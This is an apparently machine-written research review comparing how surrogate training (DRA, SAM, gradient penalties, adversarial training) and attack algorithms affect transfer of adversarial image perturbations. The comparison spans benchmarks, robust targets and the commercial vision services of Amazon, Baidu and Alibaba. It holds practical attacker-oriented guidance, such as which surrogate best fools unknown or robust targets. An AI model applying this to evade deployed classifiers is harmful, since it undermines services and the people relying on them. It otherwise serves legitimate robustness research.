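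"Better attack algorithms" also include methods that change how the gradient passes through the network or that attack its internal features. Trained surrogates compare well with these. Under the plain attack, the best such method on ResNet50 leaves the targets at 68.5% accuracy, 21 points higher than adversarial training does. Under the strong attack, many of these methods bring no improvement. The skip gradient method (SGM), which relies more on the network's shortcut connections, still helps. It leaves the targets at 32.0% accuracy, about the same as LGV and 5 points higher than the Bayesian surrogate.

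An attacker can lower target accuracy further by changing the surrogate's architecture. Li and colleagues combined the strong attack with a method that treats each layer of a vision transformer as a separate classifier. With the transformer DeiT-B as the surrogate, average target accuracy fell to 18.6% without any retraining. The four kinds of training in the table were tried only on ResNet50, so the benchmark results don't show what they would add to a transformer.

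The comparison also slightly favours attack algorithms. Li and colleagues chose the strong back-end using standard surrogates, then applied it to trained surrogates downloaded from the original papers' repositories, without searching for the best set of transformations for each one. They also tested only one adversarially trained surrogate, so their result doesn't cover other training budgets.

### The 2026 benchmark

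Wang and colleagues' results are much more favourable to DRA. They used 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, usually with momentum as the back-end. Most of the attacks, including those below, start from a ResNet50. The 13 targets are the ResNet50 itself, seven other standard networks and five defended systems, such as an adversarially trained classifier and programs that clean up an image before classifying it.

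The table gives average success rates (%) for some of the methods. The last two columns are averages of the individual target scores.

| Method | What it changes | All 13 targets | Seven other standard networks | Five defended systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (baseline) | Nothing further | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) | Attack | 67.9 | 71.7 | 56.6 |
| Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) | Attack | 77.5 | 86.7 | 60.3 |
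| Operator-perturbation attack (OPS) | Attack | 91.2 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Dark Surrogate Model | Training | 58.3 | 63.7 | 45.9 |
| Model Alignment | Training | 66.1 | 72.6 | 51.0 |
| Adversarial Weight Tuning | Weights during the attack | 74.4 | 80.9 | 60.5 |
| DRA | Training | 86.4 | 88.2 | 82.3 |

GRA averages gradients from several points near the image and takes smaller steps where the direction keeps reversing. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high even at the worst nearby point. OPS combines random image transformations with random perturbations. On the training side, Yang and colleagues trained the Dark Surrogate Model on a teacher's labels for mixed images. Model Alignment fine-tunes the surrogate so that its predictions agree more closely with those of a second, independently trained network.

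Adversarial Weight Tuning is part training method and part attack algorithm. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024) describes a two-level optimization that adjusts the surrogate's weights and the perturbation together, without extra training data. Like MEF, the method is designed to find a perturbation in a flat region of the loss. MEF scores 3 points higher without changing the weights, although the two are level on the defended systems.

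Neither approach is clearly ahead overall. Training methods score from well below GRA to well above it, and DRA beats every attack in the table except OPS. But OPS, on a standard surrogate, beats DRA by 8 points on the seven standard networks and matches it on the defended systems. The average over all 13 targets also gives most of the attacks an advantage, because it includes the standard ResNet50 they ran on, where success is usually close to 100%. The Dark Surrogate Model is a separately trained network, so it doesn't get this advantage, and its adversarial examples fool the standard ResNet50 only 82.5% of the time.

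Wang and colleagues classify LGV and the Bayesian surrogate separately, as attacks on several models, and report scores of 58.8% and 74.1%. A simple attack on four different networks at once scores 66.8% in the same class. The benchmark doesn't combine any of the trained surrogates with OPS or another strong attack, so it can't show how much of DRA's advantage would remain with such an attack.

### How DRA works

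Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, observe that classifiers usually agree on images like their training data and become unreliable on other images. An attack that pushes an image out of its class's natural distribution should therefore fool many classifiers at once. An image becomes more typical of class $y$ as it moves along the gradient of $\log p_D(x|y)$, where $p_D(x|y)$ is the true probability density of images of that class. Generative models can create an image by repeatedly following this gradient with added noise. An attacker can move against the gradient to make the image less typical of its class, or follow the gradient of another class in a targeted attack.

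Nobody knows the true density, so Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the surrogate to make its own gradient approximate the missing one. They build on score matching, a technique from generative modelling. Write $p_\theta(y|x)$ for the surrogate's probability for the true class and $\ell=-\log p_\theta(y|x)$ for its loss. Under mild conditions, score matching relies on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\nabla_x\log p_\theta(y|x)-\nabla_x\log p_D(x|y)\right\rVert_2^2=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert_2^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\nabla_x^2\ell\right)\right]+\text{constant}.$$

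The right-hand side contains only the surrogate's derivatives, so the attacker can estimate it from training images. The first term is the square of the IR penalty. The second rewards upward curvature, which places natural images at low points of the loss. DRA is therefore similar in part to gradient regularization, but it does more than smooth the surrogate. The attack loop stays the same after fine-tuning.

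Zhu and colleagues show that the resulting perturbations contain recognizable parts of the target class. In one example, a targeted attack at a budget of 32/255 adds visible features of corn to a photograph of a tree frog.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about DRA

The benchmarks differ in their back-ends, budgets, targets and numbers of steps. Li and colleagues repeated their test at a budget of 16/255, so readers can separate the effect of the back-end from that of the budget. The table gives average target accuracy (%) in TA-Bench.

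| Budget | Attack | Standard surrogate | DRA surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Plain | 87.79 | 48.55 |
| 8/255 | Strong | 35.70 | 51.10 |
| 16/255 | Plain | 76.99 | 13.43 |
| 16/255 | Strong | 15.30 | 14.66 |

At 16/255, DRA fools the TA-Bench targets 86.6% of the time under the plain attack and 85.3% under the strong one, close to its 88.2% on the seven standard networks of the 2026 benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in what they compare DRA with. DRA has a large advantage over a standard surrogate with a simple attack but almost none over the same surrogate with a strong attack.

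The larger budget explains why DRA ties with the baseline under the strong attack instead of losing to it by 15 points. At 8/255, the strong attack alone clearly beats the best training alone, but at 16/255 it lowers accuracy by 61.7 points, compared with 61.8 for adversarial training and 63.6 for DRA. Adversarial training also becomes useful when combined with the strong attack, lowering accuracy from 15.3% to 9.7%.

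The defended systems contribute to DRA's high rank in 2026 too. DRA leads MEF by only 1.5 points on the seven standard networks but by 22 on the defended ones. Averaged over the standard networks alone, DRA would look like one of several good methods.

The number of steps probably matters less. With a standard ResNet50 at 16/255, I-FGSM reaches 23.0% success after 100 steps in TA-Bench and 19.6% after 10 steps in the 2026 benchmark. This is only a rough check because the targets differ, but the small difference suggests that the step count explains little of a gap as large as DRA's.

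None of this explains why the strong back-end helps a standard surrogate so much and a DRA surrogate not at all. At 8/255, it lowers target accuracy by 52 points for the standard surrogate, 43 for LGV, 36 for the Bayesian surrogate and only 4 for the adversarially trained one. For DRA, it raises target accuracy by 3 points. Random resizing, one of the transformations in the back-end, is known to cause problems for adversarially trained surrogates.

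### Input diversity and robust surrogates

In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen ran the momentum attack with and without input diversity (random resizing and padding). They used a standard ResNet50 and a robust, adversarially trained ResNet50 as surrogates, and attacked four targets on ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255. The table gives average success rates (%).

| Surrogate | Momentum only | Momentum and input diversity |
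|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0 | 58.6 |
| Robust | 76.0 | 65.7 |

Input diversity raises attack success by 14.6 points for the standard surrogate and lowers it by 10.3 for the robust one, an interaction of −24.9 points. The direction was the same for all four targets. The two success curves move apart as the attack transforms the image more often.

The robust surrogate does better than the standard one when both use input diversity, and the best result in the table comes from the robust surrogate without it. Robust training helps more than input diversity in this table, but the perturbation budget is large. When Jiang and Chen repeated the test at 4/255, the standard surrogate with input diversity reached 47.1% and the robust one without it only 34.9%.

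They also varied the strength of adversarial training while keeping the architecture and training recipe fixed. The budgets in the next table limit the change to each pixel value, whereas Springer and colleagues used Euclidean budgets. The target is the vision transformer Swin-B.

| Training budget | Momentum only | With input diversity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
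| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Both success columns show the familiar peak at a small training budget. The smallest amount of adversarial training tested raises success by 47 points, far more than input diversity does, and already makes input diversity harmful. Against a second target, ViT-B, however, adding input diversity made almost no difference at training budgets of 0.5/255 and 1/255, and clearly reduced success only from 2/255 upward. An attacker with a slightly robust surrogate therefore has little to gain from input diversity, though the size of the loss depends on the target.

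Jiang and Chen explain the effect as a trade-off between noise and distortion. A standard network's gradient changes a lot under tiny changes to the image. Using many resized views averages out some of this noise but also shifts the gradient's direction. A robust network's gradient is already stable, so the resized views shift its direction while removing little noise.

A simplified model makes the trade precise. Treat the surrogate's gradient as a useful signal plus random noise, and let $\rho$ be the ratio of their energies (squared lengths). Resizing turns the signal through an angle with cosine $c$ and keeps a fraction $g$ of its energy. After resizing and averaging, a fraction $\kappa$ of the noise energy remains. The squared alignment between the attack's direction and the useful one is then

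$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\ \text{ without resizing, and }\ c^2\,\frac{g\rho}{g\rho+\kappa}\ \text{ with it.}$$

Setting the second expression above the first and rearranging shows that resizing helps only when

$$\rho<\frac{c^2-\kappa/g}{1-c^2}.$$

If $c=0.95$ and $\kappa/g=0.1$, for example, the threshold is about 8. Jiang and Chen measured a ratio of 1.0 for the standard ResNet50 and 37 for the robust one, so the standard model would be below the threshold and the robust model above it.

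More direct measurements are consistent with this explanation. Averaging over 20 resized views reduced the gradient's variance to about 6% of its original value for the standard network, but raised it to 138% for the robust one, because the random resizing added more noise than it removed. The distortion was nearly the same for both networks.

However, the model doesn't predict individual surrogates well. When Jiang and Chen put measured constants into a related formula, it gave the right direction for only two of seven new surrogates. The network trained at 8/255 is another exception. Its gradient is as noisy as a standard network's, so averaging should help, yet input diversity lowers its score by 6.6 points.

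The effect is better established than its explanation. Adding input diversity lowered the success of all ten tested attack algorithms against Swin-B when the surrogate was robust, and raised the success of nine when it was standard. Many of the changes were under 2 points, and the ten tests shared the same images and models, so they are far from independent. Resizing the image did about four times as much harm as shifting it. The effect was only a few points on CIFAR-10 and almost disappeared on CIFAR-100.

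This could account for part of the TA-Bench results, since the strong back-end includes both resizing and shifting. DRA might do worse for the same reason if its fine-tuning makes the gradient more stable, and its perturbations do have the recognizable patterns typical of robust networks. This explanation is a conjecture because neither benchmark measured the stability of DRA's gradients or removed resizing from the strong attack. By the same reasoning, input diversity could hurt surrogates trained with IR or JR because they are very smooth, but Jiang and Chen tested only standard and adversarially trained networks.

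### Training against attack improvements on CIFAR-10

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of the 2023 training grid, the best training combined SAM and JR. A surrogate trained this way transferred better under plain PGD than a standard surrogate did with both momentum and input diversity, two common attack improvements.

The CIFAR-10 results seem to contradict TA-Bench, but input diversity helps much less on such small images. In Jiang and Chen's tests, transforming the image with the usual probability of one half raised success by only 2.1 to 3.9 points for four standard CIFAR-10 surrogates. Momentum helped only modestly in Miller and Vosoughi's CIFAR-10 tests. By contrast, SAM and JR together raised success by 21 to 29 points at 4/255.

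A fairer comparison would use the full set of TA-Bench transformations on CIFAR-10, or train an ImageNet surrogate with SAM and JR and use it with the strong attack. TA-Bench includes neither SAM nor JR. The Bayesian surrogate's fine-tuning resembles SAM, which is a reason to expect SAM to keep some of its benefit under a strong attack, though probably not all.

### Gains from attack settings alone

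Some of the difference between attacks comes from their settings, which papers often copy from each other. Attacks on ImageNet usually take ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, with no decay in the momentum. In *Bag of Tricks*, Zhang, Yao and Wang varied these settings for several attacks, using a VGG16 surrogate, 10,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives average success rates (%) over the other networks they tested.

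| Attack | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1 | 51.6 |
| Momentum | 55.6 | 56.7 |
| Enhanced momentum | 65.0 | 67.1 |
| Variance tuning | 69.5 | 73.8 |

Plain I-FGSM gains 15.5 points, and the other attacks gain between 1 and 4. I-FGSM is so sensitive because it transfers worse as the number of steps grows, and a single large step does better than ten small ones. Variance tuning, which corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points, keeps improving with more steps, so no single step count is fair to every attack.

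If an experiment runs I-FGSM for many steps, its standard baseline may be weaker than necessary, and changing the attack settings could provide part of the apparent gain from training. TA-Bench runs its plain attack for 100 steps, so the 40-point gains from adversarial training and DRA at 8/255 could be inflated. Nobody has checked how the best step count changes with surrogate training.

Zhang, Yao and Wang also attacked Google's image-recognition service with 100 images and five attack algorithms. The average success rate was 23.6% with the usual settings, 35.2% after tuning, and 46.0% after adding their other tricks. Tuning therefore produced about half of the total improvement, though the exact gains are uncertain with only 100 images.

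### Comparisons at equal compute

Several well-known attacks average many gradients per step, while the simpler attacks they are compared with compute only one. Variance tuning, for instance, uses 20 extra gradients per step in the tests by Zhang, Yao and Wang. An improvement could therefore come from the averaging rather than from the idea behind the attack.

Li and colleagues tested this for variance tuning, the interaction-reduced attack, which is designed to make the parts of a perturbation work more independently, and TAIG, which averages gradients along a path of images. For each attack, they built a simple baseline that applies the same kind of random change to the image, computes the same number of gradients and averages them. All three baselines gave lower average target accuracy than the attacks they imitated. This was also true when the limit was on the Euclidean length of the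 perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. Li and colleagues conclude that these attacks are probably effective because they average gradients over altered images.

The 2026 results follow the same pattern. Input diversity with one resized image per step scores 49.6% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. A version that averages the gradients of several differently resized images scores 68.1%, higher than many later, more complicated transformations. GRA, which scores 67.9%, also averages gradients over several points, so its gain of 30 percentage points over momentum was not measured at equal compute.

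Surrogates made of several networks should also be compared with baselines that use the same number of gradients per step. Checkpoint selection uses about 40, so a fair baseline would be a single network with 40 altered copies of the image. In TA-Bench, LGV and the Bayesian surrogate used only one sampled network per step, so their gains of 3.9 and 8.6 points over the strong attack required no extra gradients during the attack.

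## How the choice of target models changes the ranking

The main CIFAR-10 grid tests surrogates only against targets with standard training, but an attacker rarely knows how a target was trained. Zhang and colleagues therefore also attacked six VGG16 targets with other kinds of training. Four were trained with CutMix, Mixup, label smoothing or Cutout, and two were adversarially trained with Euclidean budgets of 0.01 and 0.05, which are small compared with the grid's largest budget of 1.

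### Augmented and adversarially trained targets

The table gives untargeted success rates (%) for ResNet18 surrogates. "Same as target" means the surrogate had the same kind of training as the target, and AT stands for adversarial training. The standard column comes from the main grid, where the attack budget is 8/255. Zhang and colleagues don't state the budget for the other columns, but the scores are similar enough that it was probably 8/255 too.

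| Surrogate | Standard | CutMix | Mixup | Label smoothing | Cutout | AT, 0.01 | AT, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4 | 79.5 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 22.5 |
| Same as target | | 54.6 | 54.4 | 46.7 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 69.6 |
| IR | 93.2 | 91.8 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 74.0 |
| JR | 91.3 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 83.5 | 41.8 |
| ER | 87.1 | 86.9 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 77.1 | 40.4 |
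| SAM | 94.1 | 96.6 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 79.3 | 35.1 |
| SAM + IR | 95.5 | 93.8 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 80.9 |
| SAM + JR | 96.6 | 97.6 | 94.5 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 47.1 |

Augmentation does little to protect a target. The standard surrogate fools the standard target 71% of the time and the augmented targets between 69% and 80% of the time. The surrogates rank in nearly the same order in all five columns.

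Copying the target's training method clearly helps an attacker only when the target was adversarially trained. The success rate then rises by 26 points at the smaller budget and 47 at the larger. Copying CutMix, Mixup or label smoothing makes the attack less successful. A CutMix surrogate fools the CutMix target 25 points less often than a standard surrogate does, and the drop for label smoothing is 26 points. Copying Cutout raises the success rate by 3 points in untargeted attacks but lowers it by 6 in targeted ones.

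Adversarially training the target also changes the ranking of the surrogates. SAM ranks second of the eight against the CutMix target but seventh against the target adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05, while IR rises from fifth to second. Between those two targets, SAM's gain over standard training falls from 1.99 to 0.62 in log-odds, and IR's rises from 1.06 to 2.28.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best surrogate is always SAM with IR or SAM with JR, whatever the target's training. Their results support this in all 12 comparisons (six targets, each with targeted and untargeted attacks). SAM with JR does best against all four augmented targets, but SAM with IR does best against both adversarially trained ones. Against the target adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05, SAM with JR scores 34 points lower than SAM with IR and 22 points lower than a surrogate with matching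 adversarial training. In targeted attacks on the same target, SAM with JR reaches 15.1% and SAM with IR 48.4%. To choose between the pairs, an attacker would need some idea of whether the target is robust.

SAM and IR also interfere less with each other when the target is robust. Their interaction in log-odds is −1.70 against the CutMix target, −0.88 against the target adversarially trained with a budget of 0.01, and −0.22 against the one trained with a budget of 0.05.

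Either pair can therefore have the higher average, depending on which targets are included. Over the four augmented targets, SAM with JR averages 96.5% and SAM with IR 94.1%. Over all six targets, the averages are 87.1% and 91.9%, and even IR alone does better than SAM with JR. If a benchmark contained only augmented targets and targets adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05, SAM with IR would overtake SAM with JR once about one target in fifteen was adversarially trained.

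At this attack budget, SAM with IR is the safer choice for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, because it loses at most a few points on the augmented targets and gains much more on the robust ones. This may not hold at 4/255, where SAM with IR scores 12 to 26 points lower than SAM with JR against the standard CIFAR-10 targets.

### Why similarity does not predict these results

In the main grid, smoothness and gradient similarity together explained most of the variation in success against each standard target. Zhang and colleagues also measured gradient similarity to the other kinds of target. The table shows the average cosine similarity between surrogate and target gradients, again for a ResNet18 surrogate and a VGG16 target.

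| Surrogate | Standard | CutMix | Mixup | Label smoothing | AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.131 |
| Same as target | | 0.064 | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.178 |
| IR | 0.139 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.174 |
| JR | 0.185 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.203 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.189 |
| SAM + IR | 0.153 | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.196 |
| SAM + JR | 0.219 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.024 | 0.224 |

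Several of these figures don't fit the success rates. A Mixup surrogate is four times as similar to the Mixup target as a standard surrogate, yet its adversarial examples fool that target 15 percentage points less often. The standard surrogate's gradients are almost perpendicular to those of the label-smoothed target, with a cosine no higher than is common between two random directions. Its examples still fool that target 72% of the time, about as often as they fool the standard target.

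Part of the reason may be that the cosine between the two gradients is measured only at the clean image. The attack takes many steps away from that image, and the gradients could become better aligned along the way. With a less smooth surrogate, they could instead start well aligned but soon lose that alignment. This would fit the Mixup surrogate, because Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth.

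Similarity also doesn't explain why IR does so well against robust targets. SAM with JR has the highest cosine similarity with the adversarially trained target, 0.224 compared with 0.174 for IR, but IR outperforms it by 2 points at a training budget of 0.01 and by 27 points at 0.05. IR's advantage more likely comes from smoothness.

The theory behind the grid gives a reason why smoothness might matter more here. The lower bound on transfer includes a term for the target, $c_G$, which is roughly the distance that an image must travel along the target's gradient before the label changes:

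$$c_G=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\neq y}\ell_G(x+\delta,y')-\ell_G(x,y)+\bar\sigma_G\,\epsilon^2/2}{\lVert\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\rVert_2}.$$

The numerator of $c_G$ is the change in loss that the attack needs, plus an allowance for the target's largest curvature $\bar\sigma_G$. Zhang and colleagues argue that $c_G$ is usually small because the target's gradient, in the denominator, is large. Adversarial training shrinks that gradient. If the numerator doesn't shrink as much, $c_G$ grows and the attack has to move the image further, which favors a surrogate whose gradient stays reliable over a longer distance. This is only a plausible reading of the results, because Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat their regression for robust targets.

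### Robust targets on ImageNet

*Defense That Attacks* tested full-size ImageNet models and found an even larger dependence on how the target was trained. Its four surrogate architectures are small (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and the vision transformer ViT-Tiny). The eight target architectures are mostly larger and include ResNets, NASNetLarge and ViT-Base. Every architecture has a standard and an adversarially trained version.

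The adversarial versions were trained with "free" adversarial training, which saves compute by using each batch of images several times in a row. Each backward pass computes gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the network and the image perturbation are updated together.

The attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages the surrogate's gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. The researchers chose it because adversarial images made with PGD transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers. They attacked 2,000 photographs, two from each class, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives average target accuracy (%), so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

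| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Adversarial training of the surrogate lowers accuracy by 6.3 points on standard targets and by 34.9 on robust ones, an interaction of 28.6 points. In log-odds the gain is 0.30 on standard targets and 1.81 on robust ones, so the choice of scale doesn't account for the difference. For a benchmark in which a share $q$ of the targets is robust, the surrogate's average advantage in points is

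$$6.3+28.6\,q.$$

Adversarial training of the surrogate would look like a modest improvement if none of the targets were robust. Its advantage would be more than three times as large, at 20.6 points, if half of them were. DRA similarly benefited from the defended systems in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

Adversarially trained targets thus resist standard surrogates better than standard targets do, but are easier to fool with robust surrogates. Some of the errors behind the 13.2% could exist without any attack, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. But such errors would lower both figures in the right-hand column, so they can't explain the 34.9-point difference between them.

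Architecture still matters when both models are robust. Accuracy falls to 9.0% when surrogate and target are both convolutional, and to 12.0% when both are transformers. If all of these figures are plain averages over pairs of models, the pairs that mix the two families must average about 22%. The transformer result is weak evidence because the design includes only one transformer surrogate and one transformer target, which gives one pair for each combination of training types. The convolutional result covers 21 pairs. Robust surrogates also beat standard ones across families, with a small exception between transformers.

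The researchers propose that adversarial training gives different networks similar robust features, and therefore a shared weakness. The CIFAR-10 cosine similarities partly support this. Adversarially training the surrogate raised its similarity to an adversarially trained target from 0.131 to 0.178, but left its similarity to a standard target unchanged.

These results don't show that the most robust surrogate is the best one for a robust target. The comparison includes only one adversarial recipe, and robustness didn't predict transfer among the 68 defended models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. The size of the gap may also depend on the budget of 16/255, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* treats as too permissive.

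### SAM transformers against robust targets

SAM's weakness against the robust CIFAR-10 targets could be general or specific to small images. The side experiment with vision transformers on ImageNet gives some evidence, because two of its six targets, both from the Inception family, were adversarially trained. The next table shows how many points the SAM version of each transformer gains over the ordinary version at 16/255, averaged over four standard and two robust targets. The stronger attack adds momentum and input diversity.

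| Surrogate | Attack | Gain on standard targets | Gain on robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | PGD | 26.6 | 11.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | PGD | 17.2 | 12.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Momentum and input diversity | 17.5 | 28.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | Momentum and input diversity | 4.1 | 14.3 |

Under PGD, the SAM transformers have a smaller advantage against robust targets than against standard ones, as on CIFAR-10. Under the stronger attack, their advantage is larger against robust targets. For ViT-B/16, the 100% ceiling on success rates explains this reversal, since the SAM version already fools three of the four standard targets more than 90% of the time. In log-odds, its gains on the two groups are nearly equal, at 1.46 and 1.35. The ceiling doesn't explain the reversal for ViT-B/32, because its gain in log-odds is still about three times as large on the robust targets.

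These averages cover only two robust models, and the SAM transformers also differ from the ordinary ones in pretraining and augmentation. Still, the averages are a reason not to dismiss SAM against robust targets based on PGD results alone.

### Disagreement among standard targets

Even among standard targets, a training choice can help against one model and hurt against another. In the CIFAR-10 grid at 4/255, adversarial training of the surrogate raised PGD success by 8.0 points against VGG16 and 4.7 against ResNet50, made no difference against InceptionV3, and lowered success by 5.4 points against DenseNet121. A study with a single target could therefore find adversarial training helpful or harmful depending on which model it used.

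DenseNet121 is also the target that the standard surrogate fools most often, 70.7% of the time. The standard surrogate's gradients may already match DenseNet121's well, so any drop in similarity would reduce success more than it does for other targets. That would explain why IR also lowers success against DenseNet121 but raises it against the other three.

However, the disagreement partly depends on the attack. With AutoAttack at the same budget, adversarial training of the surrogate helped against all four targets, by 2 to 15 points, with the smallest gain again for DenseNet121. Larger budgets also reduce the disagreement. With PGD at 8/255, adversarial training hurt by less than a point against DenseNet121, well within the error bars.

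### Commercial services

Zhang and colleagues tested all their ImageNette surrogates on the services of Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, using Mao and colleagues' test code. The table gives untargeted success rates (%), with the perturbation budget in the column headings.

| Surrogate | Amazon, 8/255 | Amazon, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
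| Standard | 9.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 53.8 | 18.6 | 52.2 |
| Mixup | 8.6 | 10.8 | 20.4 | 39.6 | 12.4 | 33.8 |
| CutMix | 8.0 | 10.8 | 19.4 | 35.0 | 12.4 | 29.2 |
| Cutout | 9.6 | 13.0 | 27.2 | 48.4 | 18.6 | 51.8 |
| Label smoothing | 9.6 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 33.6 |
| Adversarial training, budget 1 | 9.6 | 24.0 | 38.2 | 60.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial training, budget 5 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 53.4 | 15.6 | 60.0 |
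| IR | 10.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| JR | 9.8 | 22.6 | 46.4 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 79.6 |
| ER | 9.8 | 13.4 | 28.2 | 56.2 | 24.0 | 56.6 |
| SAM | 10.2 | 16.4 | 37.2 | 59.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 |
| SAM + IR | 11.0 | 28.4 | 54.2 | 63.8 | 55.8 | 93.4 |
| SAM + JR | 11.4 | 16.2 | 45.8 | 61.2 | 48.0 | 79.0 |

The differences are largest on Alibaba's service. At a perturbation of 16/255, success rates range from 29.2% with CutMix to 93.4% with SAM and IR, and the standard surrogate reaches 52.2%. SAM with IR does better at 8/255 than the standard surrogate does at 16/255, so the choice of training can matter more than doubling the perturbation.

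On Amazon's service at 8/255, by contrast, all 13 surrogates score between 7.8% and 11.4%. Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests each comes from 500 images. With that many images, a success rate near 10% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of the differences could be noise. But the ranking is similar to those on the other services, with CutMix near the bottom and the SAM pairs at the top, so a small real effect is likely. At 16/255, SAM with IR fools Amazon's service about twice as often as the standard surrogate does.

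Scores against Baidu's service seem to level off well below 100%. The six best surrogates score between 37.2% and 54.2% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and between 59.2% and 63.8% at 16/255. Testing only at the larger budget would make them look almost equally good.

Local tests predicted most of this ranking. Against the four local ImageNette targets at 8/255, average success was 27% for standard training, 31% for ER, 52% for SAM, 68% for IR and 70% for JR, close to the order on Alibaba's service. The exception is SAM with JR, which nearly matches SAM with IR locally (77% against 78%) but trails it by 8 points on Alibaba's and Baidu's services at 8/255, and by 12 to 14 points on Amazon's and Alibaba's at 16/255.

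SAM with JR falls behind in the same way against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 targets. The services might therefore behave somewhat like robust models, perhaps because of how they prepare images before classification. But the CIFAR-10 and ImageNette surrogates differ too much to confirm this from the similar results.

The targeted results are harder to interpret. On Amazon's service at 8/255, the standard surrogate's targeted score is 23.0%, more than twice its untargeted score. The CutMix surrogate scores 22.2%, but in targeted attacks on local models at that budget, CutMix surrogates scored at most about 3% against any target, so most of the 22% can't come from the attack. A lenient rule for matching Amazon's multiple labels might count many accidental hits. The targeted scores on Alibaba's service look more normal. At 16/255, they are 3.0% for CutMix, 6.4% for standard training, 13.8%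 for adversarial training with a budget of 1, and 18.0% for SAM with IR.

### The conflict with *Transfer Attacks Revisited*

Mao and colleagues tested commercial services in 2022 and reached quite different conclusions. They found no strong correlation between transfer and either adversarial training or data augmentation, and concluded that properties of the surrogate interact so chaotically that trial and error is the only way to find a good surrogate. Zhang and colleagues say their own results contradict these findings, but much of the conflict could come from differences between the two studies' designs.

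One difference is in what each study holds constant. Zhang and colleagues compare surrogates of one architecture under one attack. Mao and colleagues varied both, along with several other factors, and a correlation across such varied settings can be weak even when a training choice has a real effect. Suppose that half of the settings use a choice that adds $d$ points to success, and that everything else creates a spread with standard deviation $s$. The correlation between the choice and success is

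$$r=\frac{d/2}{\sqrt{d^2/4+s^2}}.$$

If $d$ is 10 points and $s$ is 20, the correlation is only 0.24, even though 10 points would be useful to an attacker. A useful effect can therefore produce a weak correlation, and the comparison by Zhang and colleagues is better suited to measuring that effect.

The strength of adversarial training could matter even more. Averaged over three services and two attack budgets, adversarial training with a budget of 1 raises untargeted success by 12.1 points. A training budget of 5 lowers it by 0.4 points, with gains on two of the services at an attack budget of 16/255 and losses elsewhere. A study that tested only strong adversarial training would correctly find no overall effect. Mao and colleagues had a single adversarial version of the training data, so they couldn't have detected success rising and then falling as the training budget increased.

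"Data augmentation" also covers choices with very different effects. On the same average, CutMix lowers success by 10.4 points, Mixup by 8.6 and label smoothing by 7.3, but Cutout by only 1.5. An augmentation that doesn't change the labels might have almost no effect on success against commercial services, so a null result for that kind doesn't contradict the harm from CutMix.

The average also depends on which services are included. Mao and colleagues tested Google's, which Zhang and colleagues didn't. At 8/255, the surrogates perform almost equally against Amazon's service, so including it in an average shrinks any difference between them on Alibaba's.

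The results of Zhang and colleagues partly support Mao and colleagues on the chaotic interactions. On Alibaba's service at 16/255, adding SAM to IR raises success by 7.4 points, while adding it to JR lowers success by 0.6. On Amazon's, SAM adds 4.8 points with IR and subtracts 6.4 with JR. The value of SAM thus depends on the accompanying penalty and the target service. When the attack algorithm and architecture also vary, the combined results could easily look chaotic even if each interaction had a simple cause.

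But Zhang and colleagues' evidence doesn't rule out the more pessimistic view. Their service tests use one surrogate architecture, ten classes and a basic attack. Random resizing in the attack can hurt transfer instead of helping it when the surrogate is robust, so a ranking measured with PGD may not hold for other attacks.

A more decisive test would cross several adversarial training budgets and kinds of augmentation with a few architectures and attacks, then send all the images to the same services within a short period. A service's owner can replace the classifier without notice, so two studies of the same service at different times may have involved different models.

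## Baseline weights, perturbation budget, preprocessing and scoring

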